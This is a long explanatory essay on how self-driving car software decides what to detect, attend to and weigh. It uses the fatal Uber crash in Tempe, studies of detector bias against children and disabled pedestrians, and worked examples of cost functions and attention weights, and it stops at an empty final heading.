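# Attention architecture in autonomous vehicle software: what the system weighs and how outsiders can learn it

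## What an attention architecture is, and who stands outside it

A self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, is a road vehicle whose software does some or all of the driving. Suppose one is travelling down a residential street at 40 kilometres an hour. A woman is standing at the kerb. Just past her is a parked delivery van, and beyond that is a wheeled bin with one edge over the road. The car's cameras pick up all of this, along with the hedge, the shadows and the colour of the woman's coat. Most of it should not affect the driving. The woman matters because she may step out. The van matters because it is an obstacle and could hide a child. The bin is a marginal case because it is harmless where it stands but would be a nuisance if the wind blew it into the lane.

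The car's attention architecture is the set of types of information that its driving system treats as important, attends to and reacts to. Engineers settle part of it by design, for instance when they decide that the software will recognise pedestrians and give them more room than it gives posts. Training settles the rest by adjusting a neural network's internal numbers over many examples until its outputs are close to the ones its developers want. In the process, the network comes to depend on some features of the examples and ignore others. Nobody has to choose those features, and there may be nobody who knows what they are. The woman at the kerb can see the car slow down, but she can't tell whether it slowed for her, for the van or for a speed limit stored in its map.

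### Deeming important, attending, reacting

The three verbs in the definition describe different things, and a system can do one without the others.

What a system treats as important is already set before the car turns into the street. The software may have categories for pedestrians and vehicles but none for bins, which it then classes as "other object" or does not represent at all. It may recognise every van and still have no way to represent the hidden space behind one.

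Attending concerns the present situation. A car whose software gives pedestrians the highest priority can still fail to attend to a particular pedestrian because a van blocks the sensors' view of her or the software misclassifies her as a post.

A car reacts to something when information about it changes the driving. A natural test is whether the car would have taken a different path or speed had the thing been absent. If the car tracks the woman the whole way down the street but drives exactly as it would have without her, because she is standing well back, it attended to her but did not react. The test can fail when two things would each have stopped the car. If she steps into the road just as the traffic light ahead turns red, the car would still stop if only one of them were absent, so testing one item at a time wrongly indicates that it reacted to neither. Anyone who relies on the test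 therefore has to vary items in combination as well.

A system can also react to something that nobody listed. For example, if a network is trained on recordings of human drivers in which bins mostly appear on narrow streets, where people drive slowly, it could learn to slow down near bins. That dependence would be as much a part of the car's attention architecture as any category the engineers wrote down, but much harder to find.

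Relevance is a related idea in the research literature. *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2023) borrows it from information retrieval, the field behind search engines, and develops it for safety-critical decisions. Relevance mostly concerns what a system needs to take into account, whereas an attention architecture is what the system does take into account, which may include irrelevant things and omit relevant ones.

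### From the sensors to the brakes

*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, divides the work of an autonomous vehicle into perception, localisation, planning, control and system management. We can follow the woman at the kerb through these stages.

The first stage is the sensors, typically cameras, radar, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns their readings into a list of objects with types, positions and speeds. The woman might be listed as "pedestrian, one metre from the lane, standing still". Localisation works out where the car is on its map. Prediction estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, and might give the woman a one-in-twenty chance of stepping out. Some designs merge prediction with the neighbouring stages.

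The planner is the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It compares trajectories, which are candidate paths with a speed at each point. One trajectory holds 40 kilometres an hour. Another drops to 25 and moves half a metre away from the kerb. The second takes slightly longer, but it shortens the car's braking distance from about 10 metres to about 4, assuming firm braking on a dry road and ignoring the software's response time. An attention architecture settles questions such as how much a one-in-twenty chance should count against a few seconds' delay. Control then turns the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

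System management, as the survey uses the term, sits alongside this chain and covers the event data recorder and the displays that pass information between people and the car. Many designs also have an override layer, a separate set of safety rules that can stop the car whatever the planner has chosen.

Each stage can work only with what the stage before it passes on. If perception leaves the bin off the list, the planner can't weigh it, whatever its settings. An override layer with its own access to the sensors might still stop the car for the bin, in which case the car would react to something its planner never received. The attention architecture therefore has to be a property of the whole driving system.

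Some systems use an end-to-end model, which has no separate stages to inspect. It is one trained network that goes from sensor readings to driving, with no required list of objects in between. The woman may well affect what the network does, but there is no entry marked "pedestrian" to look up afterwards.

All of this holds only within the system's operational design domain, the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its designers intend it. The usual levels of driving automation, which run from 0 (fully manual) to 5 (fully autonomous), depend on such limits. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *unexpected consequences of self driving cars*, describes Level 3 as automation for known, limited environments such as freeways, where the driver can stop watching the road but must be ready to take over. He describes a Level 4 system as one that can handle all environments except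 a few, such as severe weather. Some versions of the Level 4 definition add geographical limits.

An operational design domain defines where a car should be able to drive, but not what the car takes into account there. The two are connected, because the developers of a motorway-only system have little reason to teach it about bins. But a passenger can know that the car is inside its domain without knowing whether it responds to a ball rolling out from behind a van.

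### Attention in neural networks and in drivers

"Attention" already has a technical meaning in machine learning, and the overlap causes confusion. Many neural networks contain attention layers, which compute attention weights, numbers that set how much each input contributes to a calculation.

*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic* (2019) illustrates these weights by drawing a line from the self-driving car to every other vehicle, with thicker lines for larger weights. The network in its experiments had two attention heads, meaning two sets of weights computed side by side. At a junction, one head concentrated on vehicles coming from the left and the other on vehicles in front, and a vehicle's weight tended to rise as it came closer. When the way was clear and the car could go, the weight shifted to the car itself, because the weights in such a layer must add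 up to one.

Attention weights are only a small part of an attention architecture. They cover only the inputs that reach their layer, so an object that perception has dropped gets no weight. They also belong to one calculation among many, and different attention layers do different jobs. *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (2020) trains its attention module for motion planning, whereas earlier work, according to its abstract, had applied attention only to perception tasks. A car with both kinds of attention would have two sets of weights that might not agree, and an override layer that could ignore both.

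In *Attentional Bottleneck*, a paper from the self-driving company Waymo, Kim and Bansal (2020) make a more ambitious claim for attention. They object that it is hard to interpret what triggers a deep network's behaviour. They use visual attention to identify which aspects of the input a model is using, and add a bottleneck so that the model can use only the important ones. If this works, the attention weights are decent evidence of what the network attends to. Finding out whether the car would have driven differently without a given object still takes a separate test.

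Human attention is the other source of confusion. A driver has a narrow field of sharp vision and has to point it at things, so a pedestrian can guess what the driver has noticed. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2018) describes an encounter between road users as a form of negotiation in which both parties have to share their attention on a common goal, such as crossing a junction, and coordinate what they do. A self-driving car can have sensors that cover every direction at once. It selects what to attend to later, in software, where a pedestrian can't observe the selection. She may well assume that a car covered in cameras has seen her. Her image probably has reached a sensor, but she can infer very little from that about what the planner will do.

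### Who the outsiders are

An outsider here is anyone without access to the software, whether a passenger, a pedestrian, another driver, an investigator, a regulator or an ordinary citizen. Outsiders may find it hard to predict how self-driving cars will move. In *Technological Opacity, Predictability, and Self-Driving Cars*, Surden and Williams (2016) treat this as a legal problem and ask what the law could do to make the cars more predictable.

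Different outsiders need different information. In Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, divided them into users, safety certification agencies, accident investigators, lawyers or expert witnesses, and wider society. His principle was that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision. The five groups became the framework for a draft standard, which *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains in detail. The engineering body IEEE published the finished version in March 2022 as the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient finds meaningful, and explainability as the part of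 transparency that non-experts can use.

Users want to know what the system is doing and why. Winfield and colleagues imagine the owner of a care robot asking why it just did something, or what it would do if she fell over. Answers to the second sort of question help her build a mental model, a working idea of what the machine notices and what it will do next. A passenger needs the same from a car to judge how far to trust it. Omeiza and colleagues point out that people underuse a system if they trust it too little, and use it for things it can't do if they trust it too much.

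Drivers of semi-autonomous cars are outsiders too, even with their hands on the wheel. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) is about their folk theories, the explanations they come up with when they can't see how the software works. It proposes giving drivers a view into the software's decision-making and a real way to contribute to improvements.

The woman at the kerb is in a worse position because she has no screen and no contract with the company. If the car is 25 metres away, she has a little over two seconds. The 2017 list covered her only under "wider society", whose needs Winfield proposed to meet with accessible, documentary-style science communication. By 2021 the group had become "the general public and bystanders". The first level of transparency for this group requires that the system is unlikely to be mistaken for anything but an autonomous one, and that it identifies itself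 at the start of an interaction. Further levels call for warnings and for information about the data it collects. These requirements are reasonable, but none of them would tell her whether the car has detected her. The combined group hides the difference between a citizen with a view on whether such cars belong in the city, who needs to know the cars' standing priorities, and a bystander, who needs immediate information about the car in front of her.

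Safety certifiers have more time and can demand more. At the lowest level, they get documents showing how the maker tested the system, including a technical specification. Higher levels may require source code and, for systems that learn, details of the training data's contents and origin. Certifiers are concerned with what the system gives weight to across its whole operational design domain, including cases that may come up once in a million kilometres.

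Accident investigators need to reconstruct a single event. Omeiza and colleagues cite a scenario from the International Telecommunication Union in which an unoccupied self-driving vehicle hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, with no eyewitnesses. Investigators would have to establish whether the vehicle detected her, how it classified her, and whether that affected its speed. Winfield and colleagues want investigators to have a record of the events leading up to an accident and, ideally, the details of the internal decision process. They consider a recorder like an aircraft's black box essential. Lawyers and expert witnesses then have to interpret what the investigators find. They may also want evidence about the company, such as its quality management or an ethical risk assessment, because a court may care whether the company overlooked the possibility of a child behind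 a van or decided not to plan for it.

Omeiza and colleagues use finer categories. They list pedestrians with reduced mobility separately from other pedestrians, which makes sense if the software was trained on few examples of wheelchairs. They also count developers among the people who need explanations, although developers are insiders who can read all the code and every number in the network. Winfield and colleagues concede that transparency can be very difficult to design into systems that use neural networks or continue to learn. An engineer at the company could look up any weight in the network and still be unable to tell whether the car slows down for bins.

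## From sensor readings to recognised objects

The perception software has to put a woman at the kerb on its list of objects before the planner can weigh her safety against a few seconds' delay. Much of what the sensors pick up never reaches that list, because it falls below a numerical cut-off or fits none of the software's categories. The car's developer and its suppliers chose most of these cut-offs and categories.

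### What the sensors can register

Each kind of sensor misses something. A camera records colour and brightness, so it can show the colour of a traffic light, but it needs external light, and a single image doesn't directly measure distance. Lidar measures positions accurately and works in the dark because it supplies its own light. However, its laser points spread out with distance, so a person far down the road may return only a few. Radar measures distance and speed well but shape poorly.

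The US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the full set of sensors on the Uber test car involved in a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a roof-mounted lidar with a range of over 100 metres, a distance a car covers in five seconds at 72 km/h. It also had eleven cameras and eight radars, which alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wide one reaching 65. Uber chose the sensors and their positions, but a unit supplied by the lidar's manufacturer, Velodyne, did the first round of processing and so shaped the data before Uber's software received it.

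The car also carried twelve ultrasonic sensors and a set of close-range cameras. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical paper from the same investigation, notes that neither was in use at the time of the crash. An outsider who counted the devices on the car would have overestimated what the software was receiving.

### Types, thresholds and tracks

Iapaolo (2023) points out in *The system of autono-mobility* that "machine perception" is a human-sounding name for a set of statistical models. The usual model for camera images is a detector, a neural network that draws a box around part of the picture and assigns it an object type and a confidence score, often between 0 and 1.

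The type comes from a fixed list, which in Uber's software was vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". The list can be no finer than the labels in the detector's training data. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026) observe in *PMMA* that widely used driving datasets, including KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset, do not separate pedestrians who use mobility aids from those who don't. The people who wrote the labelling instructions therefore determined which types a detector trained on those images can tell apart. Such a detector would give the woman at the kerb the same label as any other pedestrian, even if she walks with a stick and needs twice as long to cross.

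The software then makes a second selection, based on the confidence score. Suppose the woman is half behind the van and the detector gives her a score of 0.45. If the developer has set the threshold at 0.5, the software discards the detection, and the planner receives the same input as it would if the pavement were empty. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 keeps her, but it also keeps a shadow that the detector scored as a pedestrian at 0.35, and the car may brake for it. No threshold eliminates both errors, so somebody has to decide how to trade missed people against false alarms. Some designs instead pass the score along with the object, which moves this trade-off into the planner.

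Different sensors can give conflicting readings of the same object. Uber's software combined lidar, radar and camera data using a ranking that favoured some tracking methods over others and recent observations over older ones.

A single camera or lidar detection gives an object's position but not its direction of travel. Tracking software infers the direction by matching each new detection to earlier ones, using location and sometimes appearance. When a match fails, the software starts a new track and no longer uses the object's earlier movements to predict its next ones.

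Such failures are common even in easy conditions. Liu and colleagues filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, walkers and canes in a Montréal car park and tested combinations of five detectors and three trackers. On the longer test clip, the best combination produced 451 tracks instead of 35. It scored 69 out of 100 for detecting people and 44 for keeping their identities consistent. On the other clip, the best combination produced 34 tracks instead of 17. These figures come from a camera on a four-metre pole, and a car's lower, moving viewpoint would change them. But they show that a system can detect someone most of the time and still lose track of where she has been.

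### What a stored map adds

Many systems also use a detailed map. Uber made its maps by having people drive a car along each route while its sensors recorded kerbs, road markings, signs, traffic signals, slopes and buildings. To work out where the car was, the software compared live sensor readings, mainly from the lidar, with this map. The mapped route also served as the car's initial plan, which the software adjusted as it detected objects.

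A map can show a bend or a junction that the car's sensors can't detect yet, but it doesn't show people, and it goes out of date when the road changes. A map can also affect the software's predictions of what people will do. Uber's engineers, for example, wrote their software to treat a pedestrian near a marked crossing differently from one anywhere else on the road.

### The Tempe crash

This distinction mattered in the Uber crash on the evening of 18 March 2018. Uber changed the software within months, but the NTSB recorded in unusual detail how a driving system can detect a person for several seconds without responding.

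At 9.58 p.m. a Volvo running Uber's experimental software was heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 72 km/h. The road was dry and had street lighting. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the car's left, pushing a bicycle, about 115 metres short of the next crosswalk. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was looking down at a phone streaming a television show. Radar first picked up the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 107 metres away.

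The table follows the timeline that NTSB investigators built from the car's own data, with speeds converted to km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Speed | Type assigned | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Continued |
| 5.2 | 72 | Other (lidar) | Standing still | Continued |
| 4.2 | 72 | Vehicle | Standing still | Continued |
| 3.9 | 72 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Continued |
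| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 | Alternated between vehicle and other | Alternated between standing still and the left lane | Continued |
| 2.6 | 72 | Bicycle | Standing still | Continued |
| 2.5 | 72 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Continued |
| 1.5 | 70 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 70 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Steering plan no longer possible; held back braking |
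| 0.2 | 65 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | | | Operator took the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the alert because it was approaching a right turn at the next junction, not because of the pedestrian. It then hit and killed the pedestrian, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its type. Whenever the type changed, the software stopped using the past positions. An object of type "other" had no goal either, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. The software gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of travelling along that lane. Even when the pedestrian's type stayed the same for a moment, it was the wrong type and came with the wrong goal. None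 of the predictions put her in front of the car until the last second and a half, although her successive positions formed a line across the road.

Classifying her correctly would have solved only part of the problem, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. According to the *Vehicle Automation Report*, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

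Uber had reason to expect people to cross there. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers, and the company's training course prepared them to do so. A one-day count that June found 66 people on foot along a nearby stretch of the avenue, which had no pavement.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a change in braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The software then held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It didn't alert the operator when this second began. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car could still avoid the collision after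 the delay, it would brake up to those limits. If it couldn't, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without using full braking to make the impact less severe.

The delay made things worse, but most of the chance to avoid the crash had already been lost while the software was changing its classification. Rough arithmetic suggests that braking from 1.2 seconds before impact, with the force building no faster than Uber's limit allowed, would only have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to around 55. When radar first detected her, braking at an ordinary 3 metres per second squared would have stopped the car in about 65 metres, well short of her.

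The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could have served as an override layer. Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between competing commands. In a test-track reconstruction by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

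The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's weak safety procedures and supervision, the pedestrian's impaired decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's past positions even when its classification changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing anywhere. Uber also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking even when it could only make a crash less severe. It raised the limit on how fast braking could build up, from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed, and left Volvo's system on. By the same rough arithmetic, the new limit would have brought the impact speed below 40 km/h even if the car had recognised the danger just as late. In Uber's own simulation, however, the newer software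 classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

These are the documented changes at one company. End-to-end models avoid this fault because they have no type label whose change could erase a track, but they can still lose track of a person in other ways.

### Which road users go undetected

The software detected the woman in Tempe but classified her as the wrong types of object. It may fail to detect other people at all. Researchers measure such failures with the miss rate, the share of labelled people in a set of test images whom a detector fails to find. They usually count a person as found if the area shared by the detector's box and the hand-drawn box is more than half the total area the two boxes cover.

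Pedestrian detectors miss children much more often than adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight open research detectors on 8,311 street images from four datasets. On average, the detectors missed 24% of adults and 44% of children. The figures were 19% and 41% by day, and 38% and 63% at night. The researchers labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly in plain view, so distance and obstructions can't explain many of these misses.

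Better detectors did not close the gap. One called Faster R-CNN missed 5% of adults but 26% of children. Li and colleagues suggest this is because children fill smaller boxes and detectors are less accurate on small objects. A weakness of the study is that its sample included only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults, and the published percentages imply that only about 70 of those children appeared in night images. Still, the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset, and *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), an earlier audit, also found that leading detectors performed worse on children.

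The results for sex and skin tone were less clear. Detectors missed men and women about equally often by day, but at night they missed women 3.4 percentage points more often. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) reported a skin-tone gap of just over 7.5%, but the later version of the paper puts the average difference at 0.44 percentage points, which is not significant.

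Posture and partial cover also affect detection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the recent YOLOv12, on the EuroCity Persons Dense Pose dataset. Hiding the joints of the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head or upper body. This puts people standing behind parked cars at a disadvantage, because the car covers their legs first. The paper also compared groups at several confidence thresholds, which is useful because the gap between groups may differ from one threshold to another.

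Evidence on disabled pedestrians is thinner, partly because most datasets don't label them. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an earlier collection of over 17,000 images with separate classes for wheelchairs, crutches and walking frames, but those images were taken indoors, in places such as hospitals. Liu and colleagues' outdoor dataset has about 28,000 images and nine categories. They scored detectors by average precision, which falls when a detector misses people, raises false alarms or assigns the wrong category. After training on the dataset, their best detector scored 72 out of 100 for people propelling their own wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without aids and only 9 for cane users.

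The detector scored low on cane users because it often classified them as ordinary pedestrians. A cane is presumably hard to make out because it is thin. A car would still detect a person, but not that she might need longer to cross. The high score for wheelchair users suggests that they are not inherently hard to detect once the training data includes them. That score is probably inflated, though, because the training and test images showed the same three wheelchairs in the same car park, with graduate students playing the users.

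Wheelchairs vary widely, but Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* that existing datasets record only whether a wheelchair is present, not what kind it is. They trained models on images from outside sources and tested them on 467 new photographs. The image networks did well on clear pictures and worse under strong blur.

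### Do the tested detectors run in deployed cars?

All of these studies tested research models, most of which anyone can download, rather than software from cars in service. The models have some overlap with industry software, since Li and colleagues note that the Apollo driving system uses the YOLO series, and one of their eight detectors, YOLOX, extends that series. Jie Zhang, a co-author, argued in MobileSyrup (2023) that manufacturers keep their detection software secret but usually build on the same open-source systems, so "we can be quite sure" they have the same biases.

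Two companies can start from the same network design and train it on very different images. Outsiders can't check how many children those images contain unless a rule requires the company to report it. According to Biometric Update, the self-driving company Waymo has said that its cars don't rely on camera images alone. This is a fair objection to applying camera-only miss rates to a car with lidar, which can measure a small body in the dark. But extra sensors don't guarantee correct recognition. In Tempe, the lidar detected the woman and the software still misclassified her.

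Outsiders can directly test the emergency braking in production cars, although this is driver assistance and not a self-driving system. In a 2025 test that Government Technology described, two models hit a mannequin moving across a laboratory crosswalk in almost every scenario, though they often slowed from their starting speed of 40 km/h. A third, the Subaru Forester, hit it only once. A study covered in Streetsblog San Francisco's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) advised against relying on automation alone to detect and avoid pedestrians. Such tests measure the software that people drive with, but a tester who sees a car hit the mannequin can't tell whether the detector missed it, a threshold filtered it out or a braking rule kept the car from stopping.

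## How the planning software weighs what it is given

After the software detects a woman at the kerb, the planner has to weigh her safety against the time the car would lose by slowing down. Developers can write this trade-off into a formula, fit it to recordings of human drivers, or leave it to the attention layers of a neural network. One planner can use all three methods, but they differ considerably in how much anyone can later learn about the trade-off by inspecting the planner.

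### An explicit cost function

A cost function gives every candidate trajectory a number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest. A minimal one looks like this:

J = w_r × collision risk + w_d × delay + w_c × discomfort

J is the total cost, and the three w's are weights that the developers choose.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a car has a collision risk of 0.02 and no other penalty if it keeps its speed. If it slows, the risk falls to 0.005, but the passengers lose 3 seconds and feel 1 unit of discomfort. With a delay weight (w_d) of 2 and a discomfort weight (w_c) of 3, slowing adds a penalty of 2 × 3 + 3 × 1 = 9. It also lowers the risk penalty by 0.015 × w_r, where w_r is the risk weight. The car therefore slows only if w_r exceeds 600.

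| w_r | Cost of keeping speed | Cost of slowing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 11.5 | Keeps speed |
| 600 | 12 | 12 | Tie |
| 700 | 14 | 12.5 | Slows |

The woman, the street and the sensor readings are the same in all three rows.

An engineer can read these weights directly from the code, which makes an explicit cost the easiest kind of priority to inspect. But the weights are easy to misread. Only their ratios matter, because doubling all three changes no decision. A w_r of 600 and a w_d of 2 also imply that a collision that is certain to happen is as bad as 300 seconds of delay, which would be unacceptable in a real car. The ratio is this low because the example exaggerates the risks. If the software estimated both risks at a thousandth of those values, the threshold for w_r would be 600,000 for the same behaviour.

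Choosing the weights takes substantial human effort in simulation and on the road, and it gets harder as the scenarios get more complicated, according to *An Auto-tuning Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), which deals with the Apollo driving system. This is partly because the weights interact. In one set of trials in *Optimizing Passenger Comfort in Cost Functions for Trajectory Planning* (2018), a heavier weight on keeping to the centre of the lane lowered the cost of straying from the centre but raised the cost of being near obstacles. All the weights seemed to affect the cost of sharp curves. A developer who adjusts how closely the car keeps to its lane may therefore unintentionally change how much room it gives a parked van.

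### Whose risk counts

Calculating "collision risk" involves further choices. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes them for a planner whose code is public. It defines risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm estimate depends on speeds, masses, the angle and area of impact, and whether the person is protected by a vehicle's body. The researchers left out age and sex so that the software would not treat a child as more fragile than an adult.

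This gives the planner a separate risk for each road user on each trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues combine these risks using several principles, each with its own weight. One minimises the average risk. Another penalises differences between people's risks. A third minimises the worst harm that could come to anyone, however unlikely. Suppose one trajectory gives the passenger a risk of 0.001 and the woman 0.009, while a second gives each of them 0.006. The first has the lower average, 0.005 against 0.006, but leaves a gap of 0.008 between the two people. If only averages and gaps counted, the planner would choose the second trajectory unless the weight on the average was more than eight times the weight on the gap.

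Geisslinger and colleagues' most contestable principle concerns responsibility. The planner discounts the risk to road users who create danger by breaking traffic rules, but never to zero. A pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk, as the woman in Tempe did, could therefore count for less than one who uses it. The planner also slightly discounts the risk to all motor vehicles because their mass endangers others. Geisslinger and colleagues defend the principle as fair, and as a deterrent to people who might step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop. They also concede that someone who runs into the road may be fleeing for her life, and that the software has a limited ability to detect this.

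The researchers compared their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios with a "selfish" one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks in each group of road users, people outside the car, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced clearly lower risks than under the selfish planner, while the car's own risk stayed about the same. The simulated accidents were less conclusive, because there were few of them and total harm to people outside the car was similar under the researchers' planner and the selfish one. The equal weights were only an example. The researchers think the real values should come from a social consensus among road users, which doesn't exist yet.

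*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) uses a single switch to set whose risk counts. The switch determines whether the weight multiplies the risk to the car, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Someone who knew the weight but not the switch's position wouldn't know whose safety the planner was protecting. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) similarly offers an ethical and a selfish mode, and suggests extra weights for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

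A developer can also give something priority by setting a limit. Geisslinger and colleagues' planner has a maximum acceptable risk, and it chooses a trajectory above that limit only if it has no alternative. As long as the car can stay behind a group of cyclists, for example, it won't overtake them dangerously, however much time that would save. If no trajectory meets the requirements, the planner drops delay and comfort from the calculation and minimises risk alone. Its everyday weights on delay and comfort therefore don't indicate how it behaves in an emergency.

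### Scores learned from human driving

Developers can also infer the weights from recordings of human drivers. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a cost function that would explain the drivers' choices.

For each recorded moment, the software generates candidate trajectories and measures features of each one, such as its delay or its distance from the car ahead. It weights these features and combines them into a cost J. In the common "maximum entropy" version, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to e raised to the power −J, so trajectories with a lower J are more likely. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the trajectory the human driver took.

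In the earlier example, with w_r at 500, slowing has a cost 1.5 higher than keeping speed, so its probability is about 18%. If the recorded driver slowed, training raises w_r. At 700, slowing has a cost 1.5 lower than keeping speed, and its probability is about 82%.

The value of w_r, 700, depends on who was driving when the recordings were made and what they did; nobody chooses it. If the drivers had slowed for people at the kerb only one time in ten, and the other two weights stayed fixed, w_r would settle at about 450. A planner that always takes the lowest-cost trajectory would then never slow in this situation, even though the drivers slowed one time in ten.

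Learned weights have nevertheless done better than hand-tuned ones in several tests. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) found that they made the chosen behaviour significantly more like a human driver's. *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022) found that they reduced both errors on recorded traffic and failures in a closed-loop test, where each of the planner's decisions affects the situation it faces next. The closed-loop result is more persuasive, because a score for resemblance to human drivers favours a method that imitates them.

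Inferring priorities from learned weights is risky, even when there are only a few weights. In the second of these papers, speed and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) got small weights because their raw values are large. The paper also cautions that its weights may not reflect those in human driving.

When a planner uses only a handful of weights, a reader can at least do the arithmetic. A neural network can replace those weights. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes a scoring network with about 88,700 adjustable numbers that the company Motional trained for its planner. Motional's engineers still chose the network's inputs, one of which effectively leaves out any road user the car isn't on course to hit within four seconds. That input would not include the woman at the kerb while she stood still.

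### Attention weights inside a network

Cost weights usually stay the same from one street to the next. An attention layer computes new weights for every scene.

In a driving network, the layer can turn the car's own state into a list of numbers called a query, and each nearby object's state into a list called a key. Training determines how it does this. The layer multiplies the query and a key entry by entry and adds up the products. The result, q·k, is high when the two lists match. It then divides by √d, where d is the length of the lists, because the scores would otherwise tend to grow with the length. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

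attention weights = softmax(q·k/√d)

Softmax raises e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to one. Suppose the scaled scores are 2 for a pedestrian, 1 for a car and 0 for a bin. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

These weights are relative to one another. If the wind blew the bin away, the pedestrian's weight would rise to 0.73 although nothing about her had changed. If two more pedestrians with the same score joined her and the bin stayed, her weight would fall to 0.29, although being in a group doesn't make her safety less important.

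An object's influence on the steering also depends on its value, a third list that holds the information the layer passes on. The attention weight only sets how much of that information gets through. Suppose one entry in the value pushes later calculations towards steering away, and it is 0.1 for the pedestrian and 2 for the car. With a weight of 0.67, the pedestrian contributes 0.67 × 0.1, or about 0.07. With a weight of 0.24, the car contributes 0.24 × 2, or 0.48. The car has about seven times the effect, although its weight is little more than a third of the pedestrian's. Later layers can then amplify or cancel this result, which is one reason researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a network's decisions.

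*Social Attention for Autonomous Decision-Making in Dense Traffic*, by Edouard Leurent and Jean Mercat, is an early example of using attention to make driving decisions. They trained a simulated car to turn left at a four-way junction with up to 15 vehicles in view. The car earned 1 point whenever it drove at top speed and lost 5 for a collision, so the researchers had specified a trade-off between speed and safety before training began.

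One study compared three networks of about the same size, each trained over 4,000 episodes and with 120 random starting points. The first received a plain list of the vehicles. It tended to accelerate and crashed often. The second received a grid of two-metre squares showing where the vehicles were, and it waited until the junction was completely clear. The third used attention. It slowed at the junction, then went through gaps in the traffic, and performed best overall.

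The network's attention weights responded to small changes in what other vehicles were doing. In one scene, the simulated car had stopped and most of its attention was on an approaching vehicle that could have gone in any direction. As soon as that vehicle began to turn right, its weight dropped and the car set off. The drop may have accompanied the decision to set off without causing it, because the turn also changed the value the network computed for the vehicle, and therefore the information reaching the later layers. The weights could not have influenced the steering in this study, because the network chose only between going slower, going faster and carrying on, while a separate controller steered.

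### What end-to-end models leave to list

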